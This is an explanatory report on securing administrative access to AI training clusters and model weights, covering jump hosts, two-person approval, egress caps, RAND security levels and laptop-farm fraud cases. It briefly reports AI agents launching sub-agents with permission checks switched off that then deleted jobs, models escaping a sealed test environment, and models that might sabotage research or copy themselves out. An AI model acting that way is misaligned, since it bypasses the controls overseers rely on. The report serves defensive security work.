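# Controls on remote and offshore administrative access to AI training infrastructure and model weights

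## What is administrative access to an AI system, and who holds it?

Administrative access, which security engineers also call privileged access, is the power to configure, maintain or read a computer system at a level its ordinary users cannot reach. A chatbot's administrators can do things its users cannot, such as restart the servers, open the disks that hold the model or create accounts for colleagues. Administrators do much of this work over a network because they are often not at the large data centres that house the machines. Some live in another country or work for another company. Electricity and telecoms regulators already have rules for such access, but AI data centres have few of their own. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in July 2026, conclude that established standards specific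 to these sites are lacking.

### What there is to administer

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In a study of weight security, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gave an estimate of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) for running a model once someone has its weights. These figures are more than two years old, but the large gap between training and running costs shows why someone would steal weights. A large model's weights fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice if someone is monitoring for it. The model's architecture, the structure set before training, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it.

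The model learns on a training cluster, a set of AI chips with storage and a fast network between them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an unprecedented concentration of value at such sites, which hold weights, algorithms and training data together. Guo and Tomlinson divide a site into four zones. The computing zone does the training, and the storage zone keeps data and models. An access zone connects them to the outside and checks who is signing in, and a management zone holds the tools administrators use to configure everything else. HPCwire (2023) reported that in the supercomputer designs from which NIST took this scheme, an administrator signs in to the access zone first and from there to the management zone. MIT also abolished the unrestricted "root" login on its management machines, so administrators there now use the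 same powers through a command that records what they do.

### The layers of administration

What an administrator can do depends on the layer at which that person works.

| Layer | Can read | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system (accounts and sign-in) | Who holds which permissions | Accounts and roles, sometimes their own | Any person's or program's access |
| Control plane (software that creates and configures machines) | The inventory of machines and their settings | Which software machines start with, and who has rights on them | One machine or all of them |
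| Job scheduler | The queue and the logs of each job | Priority, placement and settings of jobs | A training run |
| Storage | Training data and saved models, unless encrypted | The same files | Access to the files, by locking or deleting them |
| Encryption keys | Whatever the keys unlock, given a copy of it | Who may use a key | Decryption, which leaves stored weights unusable |
| Management controller | Temperature, power draw, hardware state | Firmware and start-up behaviour | A server, by cutting its power |
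| Building systems | Power and cooling readings | Temperature and power settings | A whole hall |

Permissions at one layer can often be used to gain permissions at the others. An administrator of the identity system who cannot open the storage may be able to create an account that can. Companies that supply sign-in services are therefore attractive targets. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into one of them, Okta, through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. According to RAND, this put 366 companies within the group's reach. The control plane and scheduler also overlap in practice. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, a scheduler from supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which manages packaged software across many machines and does much of both jobs.

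Storage holds multiple copies of a model because a training run frequently saves its state, in files called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a fault. A late checkpoint is a nearly finished model. Copies can also exist outside the cluster. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to eventually confine them to data centres.

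Whoever controls the encryption keys can decrypt the model weights. RAND cites the Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft's Outlook, in which attackers used one cryptographic key to forge sign-in tokens and enter accounts at dozens of organisations. Ordinary chips must decrypt weights to compute with them, so an administrator of the running machine may be able to read the weights without a key. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with hardware that keeps data encrypted during use.

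A management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that works even when the server's operating system is off. Operators reach it over an out-of-band network, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the standard equipment of large AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson write that an administrator can use the controller to switch the server off and on, install firmware (the software that runs beneath the operating system) and control how the machine starts. The server's own accounts and logs offer little protection against someone with this access, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Researchers have also found flaws in these controllers, including insecure interfaces that give an outsider full remote access.

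The NIST draft leaves power and cooling systems to a separate project, although it includes attacks on them among the ways to shut a site down. A technician at a ventilation firm may hold a login to these systems. RAND cites the breach of the American retailer Target, in which intruders entered the company's network through its heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

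### Using a model, renting chips and administering a system

A customer who uses a model through a product sends it text and gets text back. In an October 2023 statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI gave this as its reason for offering outsiders its most capable models only through a programming interface, and said that the weights stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Users can still attack through distillation, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as querying a model on a large scale and training a cheaper imitation on the answers. This gives them an approximation of the model's behaviour, whereas a storage administrator could take the model itself.

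Renting chips is harder to separate from administration, because the renter administers the rented machines, though normally not the provider's control plane or management controllers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a developer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. The provider has billing records and basic data on how hard the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think the provider can probably tell from this information whether a customer is training a large model, but would need direct access to the customer's code and data to check which data the customer trains on.

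A company abroad that rents American chips gains computing power and can train its own model without access to anyone else's weights. Administrative access concerns who can reach a model already on the system, so a rule about chip rental leaves most questions about administrative access open, and vice versa. The two issues overlap when a provider rents out whole physical servers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a tenant with that much control could plant malicious firmware, which might remain after the tenancy ends.

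### Who holds it

The first group with administrative access is the developer's own staff: engineers who run the cluster, security teams, and researchers who need to work on the model directly. Fewer of them need to read the weights than to use them, and RAND notes that most uses do not require flexible access to the full file. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats employees and contractors with privileged access as a single class of risk, with motives ranging from personal grievance to espionage. It adds that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

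Cloud and data-centre operators have a different kind of access, since a technician with no permission to look at a customer's weights may still maintain the machine that processes them. How much the technician could extract depends on how the provider built its systems, but a developer that counts only the people it has authorised will miss others who might gain access. Hardware suppliers write the firmware and may connect remotely to diagnose faults. Contractors do maintenance and support for all of these companies, and RAND points out that even a cleaner's access to the right room can be enough.

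AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are the newest holders of administrative access. An agent needs credentials to launch training jobs or repair a cluster, so Guo and Tomlinson class agents as insiders, a classification that fits poorly with access rules written for people. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, also treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat. The standard's first version contains no measures specific to that threat.

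When a developer trains on a rented cluster, its own engineers administer the software and the training run, while the cloud provider administers the control plane, the storage service and the management controllers. The provider leases the hall from a data-centre company, which controls the doors and power. A server maker supplies firmware and remote support, a sign-in company runs the developer's identity system, and a cooling contractor has a login to the building controls. That makes six organisations, not counting subcontractors. This example is illustrative, and the number varies. A company like Google, which runs its own data centres and designs its own chips, needs fewer outsiders, while Anthropic, which Heim and colleagues pair with both Amazon's and Google's clouds, may need more. Responsibility is also divided. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*,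 reads the NIST draft as splitting it among operators, tenants and model owners, with most of the emphasis on operators.

### Three situations called "offshore"

Strictly, offshore access is access by a person outside the country where the system, or the authority protecting it, is located. People use "offshore" for three situations that have different remedies.

An administrator of a domestic cluster may work from abroad, such as an engineer in another time zone who covers the night shift. The authorities at home can inspect the machines but cannot easily question or arrest the person. Some of these workers hide where they are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs, then work through "laptop farms", rooms of computers that make a distant worker appear local. An employer who checks only where the laptop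 connects from would record that worker as onshore.

The problem is reversed when a domestic person administers a cluster abroad. The home authorities can reach the administrator, but not the machines, the local technicians or the keys to the building. Vetting the administrator does not protect the site from people who can enter it by force. RAND gives an extreme example from the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held staff who resisted at gunpoint.

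A foreign national who works onshore does not have offshore access in the strict sense, because no connection crosses a border, and location checks will not detect anything unusual. This access is still relevant because US law treats the release of controlled technology to such a person as an export, known as a deemed export. A person can also change categories quickly. A foreign employee who flies home and signs in from there becomes an administrator abroad, even with the same account and laptop.

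### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

Thiergart and colleagues set three objectives for protecting AI systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The corresponding harms are theft of the weights, sabotage of the model and loss of service.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, but a leak can begin with someone who received the weights legitimately. Insiders who have stolen from AI companies took other things. *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets, including chip designs, for China's benefit. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only modestly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the great majority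 of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

Theft of model weights is permanent because the thief takes a copy. The developer can fix the vulnerability, change every password and help to prosecute, but none of that deletes the stolen copy. Whoever holds it can duplicate it and run it cheaply on machines the developer cannot see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the copy may not include the safeguards the developer built around the model.

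An administrator with write access could alter training data or the weights themselves so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or image triggers different behavior. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises this possibility for insiders but acknowledges that many of its own examples look like theft of intellectual property, so the case rests more on what insiders could do than on what they have done. Sabotage can be reversed by restoring a checkpoint from before the tampering, but only if someone notices it and knows when it happened. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that return wrong results without any error message, so a model that gets worse has not necessarily been sabotaged.

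An outage is the most recoverable of these harms. In the largest clusters, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and operators routinely restart from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since then. Customers can lose more, since restoring a service does not undo the harm to a hospital or bank that depended on it during the outage. Recovery also requires an intact copy, so an administrator who can delete the checkpoints and the backups can turn an outage into the loss of the whole training run.

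An attacker may also cause an outage in order to steal. RAND describes operations in which attackers disrupt a critical service, expecting that staff rushing to restore it will bypass their own defences and connect debugging equipment to a system meant to stay isolated.

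## How can access to training clusters and model weights be restricted?

An organisation can restrict the route administrators take to a machine, limiting who gets in and for how long. These controls will sometimes admit the wrong person, so the organisation can also protect the weights stored there to limit what people can take once they are in.

### A maintenance request from start to finish

Suppose a storage server in a training cluster starts returning errors at night, and an engineer at home has to install a new driver, the software that operates the hardware. The server holds checkpoints of an unreleased model. The steps below combine common practices and are not any one company's procedure.

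The engineer first signs in with a security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge from the genuine sign-in page but gives a fake page nothing it can use. A stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Codes from a phone app offer less protection, because a caller can talk someone into reading one out. RAND found a service for bypassing such codes on sale for $400 a month. RAND also describes how an intruder talked his way past Uber's app-based check in 2022 and then ran code on more machines through the company's own security software. Even with a security key, an attacker who controls the laptop can wait for the engineer to sign in and then use the open connection. A helpdesk that replaces lost keys can also give one to an impostor. The key also does not show which country its user is in.

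The engineer therefore works from a dedicated workstation, a computer used only for administration, with no personal email and no software outside an approved list. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A dedicated workstation would not have had that program, but it could still receive a malicious update from a trusted supplier, and it does not protect against an engineer who intends harm.

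The engineer connects from the workstation to a jump host, a hardened intermediate machine, and the cluster accepts administrative connections only from that machine. This gives the security team one entrance to guard and one place to record sessions, but also gives attackers an obvious target. RAND notes that attackers exploit flaws in remote-access products within days of a fix being released. Flaws unknown to the maker can last much longer. A 2017 RAND study found a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of such a flaw and its discovery by an outside party. A jump host protects only the routes that lead through it. The cloud provider's connection to the management controllers and a hardware supplier's remote-support link may bypass it.

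Under just-in-time access, an engineer has no standing rights on a storage server and has to request them, naming the server, the fault and the time needed. Software then creates a permission for that task alone. An attacker who takes over the account when no permission is active gains very little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April 2026 and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Automated accounts are easy to overlook because no person signs in to them. The weak point of just-in-time access is the software that creates the permissions, since anyone who can change its rules can grant themselves access. Engineers may also request broader permissions than they need after a narrow one has kept them from finishing a job.

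Because the server holds checkpoints, a second person has to consent. Multi-party approval is meant to stop an authorised engineer who wants to steal or damage something, a risk the earlier steps do not address. Its value depends on how carefully the second person checks. An approver who gets ten such requests a week, some at three in the morning, may stop reading them. Even a careful approver sees only the stated reason and cannot know what the engineer will do. Two people who conspire can approve each other's requests.

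The session that follows should allow the engineer only to install a supplier-signed driver, restart the server and read its error log. The repair does not require opening the checkpoints. AI agents need the same limits, as an incident at Anthropic shows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, recounts how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the bypass.

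After an hour or two the permission expires, the jump host closes the connection and the temporary credentials stop working, so a stolen credential is useful only briefly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's programming interface, and used models outside their assigned work. They took no weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but the route had been open for several weeks. If the key had expired every hour, the contractors would have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, giving Anthropic more chances to notice.

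A new account or copied file created during the session remains after the permission expires, so RAND recommends frequently comparing each system with a trusted reference configuration. The engineer also needs a working sign-in system to begin this sequence, so organisations keep separate emergency accounts in case that system fails too.

### What a second approver and a shorter list achieve

A calculation shows why security teams want both multi-party approval and fewer administrators. Suppose that 200 people can administer a cluster, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control through stolen credentials, bribery or threats. The chance that the attacker controls none of them in a given year is 0.999^200, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough if administrators can act alone.

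If a sensitive action needs two people, the attacker must control at least two. The chance of controlling exactly one is 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 16.4%. Subtracting this from the 18.1% chance of controlling at least one leaves about a 1.7% chance of controlling two or more.

| Number of administrators | Chance that an attacker controls at least one | Chance that an attacker controls at least two |
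|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

The second approver reduces the risk about tenfold with 200 administrators and about a hundredfold with 20. Together, the two measures reduce it from 18% to 0.02%, nearly a thousandfold. The 0.1% figure is only an assumption, and the model is crude in other ways. It overstates the risk by counting pairs of administrators whom the attacker controls at different times of the year or who can't approve each other's requests. But it also ignores careless approvers, who may let an attacker succeed with only one stolen account, so the risk could be higher than estimated.

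Independence is the least realistic assumption. All 20 administrators probably sign in through one identity system, and whoever controls that system can pose as both the requester and the approver. If the identity system has the same 0.1% yearly chance of being taken over as a single administrator, the chance that an attacker can act as two people rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%, with most of the risk coming from the shared system. If the identity system's chance is 1%, the total is also about 1%, and removing a few more administrators makes almost no difference.

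RAND describes how intruders in 2015 harvested credentials from the shared account management system of a Ukrainian electricity distributor and gained control of part of the grid. Administrators may also share a laptop model, a helpdesk and a manager who can pressure two of them at once. A company can make approvals more independent by choosing the approver from another team and requiring confirmation with a key that the main identity system can't issue or reset.

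Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests that most people could work with the weights through restricted software that runs the model or an experiment for them but does not let them copy the file. Research could then continue with fewer people able to read the weights directly.

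### Protection around the weights

An attacker can choose the least protected copy of a model, so each additional copy needs the full set of controls. RAND treats keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other measures. Commercial use makes this difficult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude models on its own platforms and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and special government versions in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. A developer can be stricter with an unreleased model because no customers depend on it yet.

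Encryption with separately held keys divides power between two administrators. One manages the stored files but cannot decrypt them, while the other controls the keys but has no copy of the files. If one cloud company provides both the storage and the key service, this division depends on the company keeping the two separate internally. A developer that loses the keys also loses the model. For its highest security level, RAND recommends an irrecoverable key policy, with no alternative way to retrieve a key. This removes one way to steal a key but makes an accidental loss permanent.

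Confidential computing extends this protection to weights that a chip is currently using. It works in several steps:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
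4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights, and only the protected area can use it.

A server administrator can still switch the server off but should see only encrypted data. The protection fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets it send the weights elsewhere, or if an attacker can add a program to the approved list. An attacker may also be able to extract data through a series of individually permitted operations. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. Current AI chips still have gaps in their protection. Some rely on the server's main processor for part of it, and chip makers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks.

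Using confidential computing throughout AI development would be a large project. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety targets, shows that the company was considering a study of whether this was feasible in February 2026. The study was not one of the two ambitious security projects Anthropic chose in April. The company may be working on the technology elsewhere, but nothing in the archive suggests that full adoption is close.

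Some designs give the operator no way to log in. Amazon says its staff cannot sign in to hosts that use its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath the machines it rents out, or read a customer's memory. It says they carry out maintenance through a limited set of logged commands that do not expose customer data. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to process AI requests from its phones and computers, has no remote shell, the text interface through which administrators usually give commands. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and a phone sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running a published version. Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

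These systems protect customers' data from the operator, which is somewhat different from protecting a developer's weights from its own staff. Nitro keeps Amazon's employees out of a rented machine, but the developer's administrators can still sign in to it. Apple's approach suits servers that run the same software for every request, but would be harder to apply to a training cluster where researchers change the code every day. Removing logins gives more power to the people who write and approve the next software version, so multi-party approval has to cover software releases too.

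Management controllers need separate treatment because they work beneath all of this software. Operators usually put them on their own network, let administrators reach them only through a jump host, switch off unused functions and accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A developer that rents machines depends on its cloud provider to do this, but must do it itself on hardware it runs. In October 2026, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to its goals because it was building more of its own data centres and running more software directly on physical servers.

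### Caps on outgoing traffic

Model weights are large, so limiting how quickly data can leave a cluster makes them slower to steal. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send it out in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, which gives the security team about three months to notice it if they are monitoring for such transfers.

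The cap must apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections. If each machine had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, 100 machines could send the model out in about 22 hours. A thief might also accept a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter, which would halve the time but somewhat reduce the model's quality. A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it does not prevent sabotage or deletion.

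The lowest workable cap depends on what the cluster does. If 100,000 customers are each receiving 50 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes per token, the answers alone require 160 megabits per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte could leave in about 14 hours. A training cluster serves no customers, so its cap can be much lower, but the developer must eventually move the finished model to the machines that will run it. A traffic meter cannot distinguish this transfer from theft, so the exception to the cap needs its own multi-party approval.

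The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The example above suggests that both sides could be right about different clusters. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary caps in May 2025. It expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken through its other defences would still find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It also reported that setting the caps had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

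By August 2026, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Such a block restricts where data can go, and a cap limits how much can leave by the permitted routes. The software that enforces these controls can have flaws. The same document mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation by using a previously unknown vulnerability. That incident appears to strengthen the case for RAND's recommendation to enforce output limits in hardware, because a program that takes over a server's software could probably also change a limit set there.

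### RAND's five security levels

RAND organised its 2024 recommendations into five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are still the most common vocabulary for the subject, but they are based on assessments of technology that are now more than two years old.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of access measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
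| SL1 | Amateurs with few resources | Sign-in that needs more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | Security keys; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; strict remote-work policies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Multi-party approval; fewer people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; output limits in hardware; confidential computing |
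| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone; no alternative way to retrieve keys |

SL3 is the first level that addresses insider threats. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2, so a company could follow standard industry practice thoroughly and still be exposed to its own administrators. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two layers that rely on the same identity system would not be usefully independent, as the calculation about administrators shows.

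RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states, and opinions ranged between these extremes. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity the most. At SL5, for example, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

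RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Several groups have since worked on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Two of them helped write the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The first version, dated March 2026 and updated in June, contains 43 controls and adapts NIST's general catalogue of security measures to AI. Its goal is SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan those years ahead.

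RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for sites that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build such a site now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It would be harder to apply to a training cluster, where the software changes constantly.

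Other proposals concern who should pay and who should set the requirements. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme in the United States to reach that level, which he helped to define at RAND. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that begins with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. Governments could then make the standard a condition of procurement or export. The paper also recommends public funding for neglected research, including ways to stop AI chips leaking information through physical signals.

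Anthropic has tested how working on isolated networks affects productivity. In early 2026 it described a project to simulate its main workflows on isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In May it postponed the first phase to September and wrote that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it announced that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". This is more optimistic than its position in May, but Anthropic has not published the productivity figures that would help other developers judge it.

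### What the developers say they do

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic counted more than 100 new security controls, and it requires partners that host its models to have equivalent ones, including approval for access and protection against insiders. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so the controls did not apply everywhere.

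In the document, Anthropic claims less protection against administrators than these measures might suggest. It divides insiders into two classes. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, and the controls are meant to stop them. "Sophisticated" insiders have access to those systems or can request it for a limited time, and Anthropic placed them outside the scope of the standard. This second class would include most administrators of a training cluster, although two-person approval may well stop one of them from acting alone.

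This exclusion was still in place according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The commentary adds that Anthropic also excludes state attackers who use new combinations of unknown flaws, and that the company believes no leading AI developer can currently stop them. The listed controls include hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. The location rule is the most relevant to remote work, although a network location does not prove where a person is. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten listed controls from the public version and did not identify which six. It has good reason to keep weaknesses from attackers, but readers cannot tell how far any particular control applies.

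Anthropic intends to complete a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. It says its current safety policy treats such targets as public goals on which it will grade its own progress, rather than as hard commitments.

In June 2024, OpenAI described a similar system in which access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. The briefer documents it published with new models in 2025 listed access control, infrastructure hardening, limits on outgoing traffic and monitoring, but didn't explain how each one worked. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, with stricter levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels are targets for protection,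 and the framework includes little about how Google's administrators reach the weights.

The companies describe their controls in much more detail than outsiders have verified. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and has hired outside specialists to attack its systems. It reported that an external review of its early designs produced important suggestions, but did not say what they were. These certifications show that an auditor examined a company's controls against a general standard, but not that the controls would stop a hostile administrator or a capable state from getting the weights.

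In a more demanding outside test in February and March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the tester found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test did not examine two-person approval or the traffic caps around the weights.

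## How can an organisation know who and where an administrator is?

Approvals and expiring permissions apply to an account, so their value depends on knowing who is using that account and where that person is. An organisation may want to exclude administrators because of their location, citizenship or employer, or because a particular foreign state could force them to cooperate. An administrator can pass some of these four tests and fail others.

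### Four tests that can disagree

Location means where the administrator is, which may not be where their laptop is. It determines which police can arrest the administrator or seize their equipment. Nationality matters because the American deemed-export rule depends on it. The employer decides who vets, supervises and dismisses the administrator. If the employer is a contractor, the developer may never have seen its vetting procedures.

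An administrator is exposed to legal compulsion if a foreign state can order them, or their employer, to hand over data or access. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad, so a European customer of an American cloud company has a similar concern. A state can also pressure an administrator's relatives without using any law.

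The three invented administrators below all work on an American developer's cluster.

| Administrator | In the United States? | US citizen? | Employed by the developer? | Exposed to foreign compulsion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American on the developer's staff, working from Shanghai | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, while there |
| Chinese citizen on the developer's staff in San Francisco | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly, through Chinese law, relatives or visits home |
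| American in Ohio, working for a foreign company's US subsidiary | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly, through the parent company |

A citizens-only rule would admit the engineer in Shanghai, whom Chinese police could detain most easily, and exclude the one in San Francisco. A rule based on location would do the reverse. An organisation can confirm an administrator's employer from a contract and nationality from a passport, but it needs to check location at every session. It also has to judge how exposed the administrator is to compulsion, because no single document can settle that.

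### What each check can prove

Every connection to a jump host comes from a network address, and commercial databases match addresses to countries. The address shows where the last visible machine on the route is. A virtual private network relays traffic through a server elsewhere, so the jump host receives that server's address rather than the user's.

Response times give firmer evidence of location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal must travel there and back. No relay can make a distant machine reply faster than that. But the limit applies only to the machine that replies, which a person on another continent may be controlling.

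A managed device is a computer that the employer issues and configures. It can hold a secret key that identifies it, so a login proves that the employer's machine is being used, and often that its security software is running, but not who is typing. A hardware security key proves that someone has the key registered to the account. Many models need a touch, which suggests that a person is beside the computer, though that person could be an accomplice. A fingerprint reader narrows the possibilities to whoever enrolled the fingerprint, which helps only if the employer verified that person's identity at enrolment.

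A supervised terminal room gives better evidence of both identity and place. Administrators can reach the system only from fixed terminals in a room where a guard compares each face with a photograph and a supervisor watches the work. This links a specific person to each session. It does not show that the name in the personnel file is genuine, or that the supervisor understands the commands. It also removes most of the convenience of remote administration, because an engineer at home must travel to the room to repair a fault. A developer could require the room only for a few tasks, such as moving weights or changing encryption keys.

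Background checks compare a name with criminal, employment and education records. If an applicant has stolen the name, the check returns the victim's history, which may be clean. Even an accurate result describes only the past, and an employee's debts, relationships or second job may change a year later.

A security clearance adds a government investigation that draws on records private employers cannot search. It means that officials found the risk acceptable on the information they had, which does not rule out a leak. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. Much of the AI workforce also cannot get clearances, because the United States normally grants them only to citizens who need them for government work.

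Checks on who and where an administrator is add little if they are not independent. One accomplice in the United States can keep the employer's laptop at home, connect it from an American network address and touch the security key, so an administrator working from abroad can pass all three checks.

### North Korean workers hired as Americans

American prosecutions over North Korean IT workers who used laptop farms show how these checks can fail together. Employers sent the laptops to American addresses, where paid helpers kept them running.

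The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes the case of Matthew Knoot of Nashville. Companies sent laptops to his homes addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Knoot installed remote desktop software, and a North Korean in China did the work. The employers believed they had hired an American in Tennessee with no obvious exposure to a foreign state. They were wrong about the worker's location and nationality, and he was earning money for a government that could compel him. Only the employer test gave a correct answer, but it didn't help because the companies had hired him themselves.

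Other cases were larger. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) covers Christina Chapman. Her victims included a major television network and a car maker, according to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*. Fortune (2025) reported that she filled out identity forms to make the workers appear to be in the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, and its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* covers Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities to the workers.

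| Defendant | US companies affected | Money involved | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | Over $17 million in revenue | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | Over $5 million in revenue | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | Over $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | Over $943,000 in salaries | 18 months |
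| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 in salaries | 18 months |

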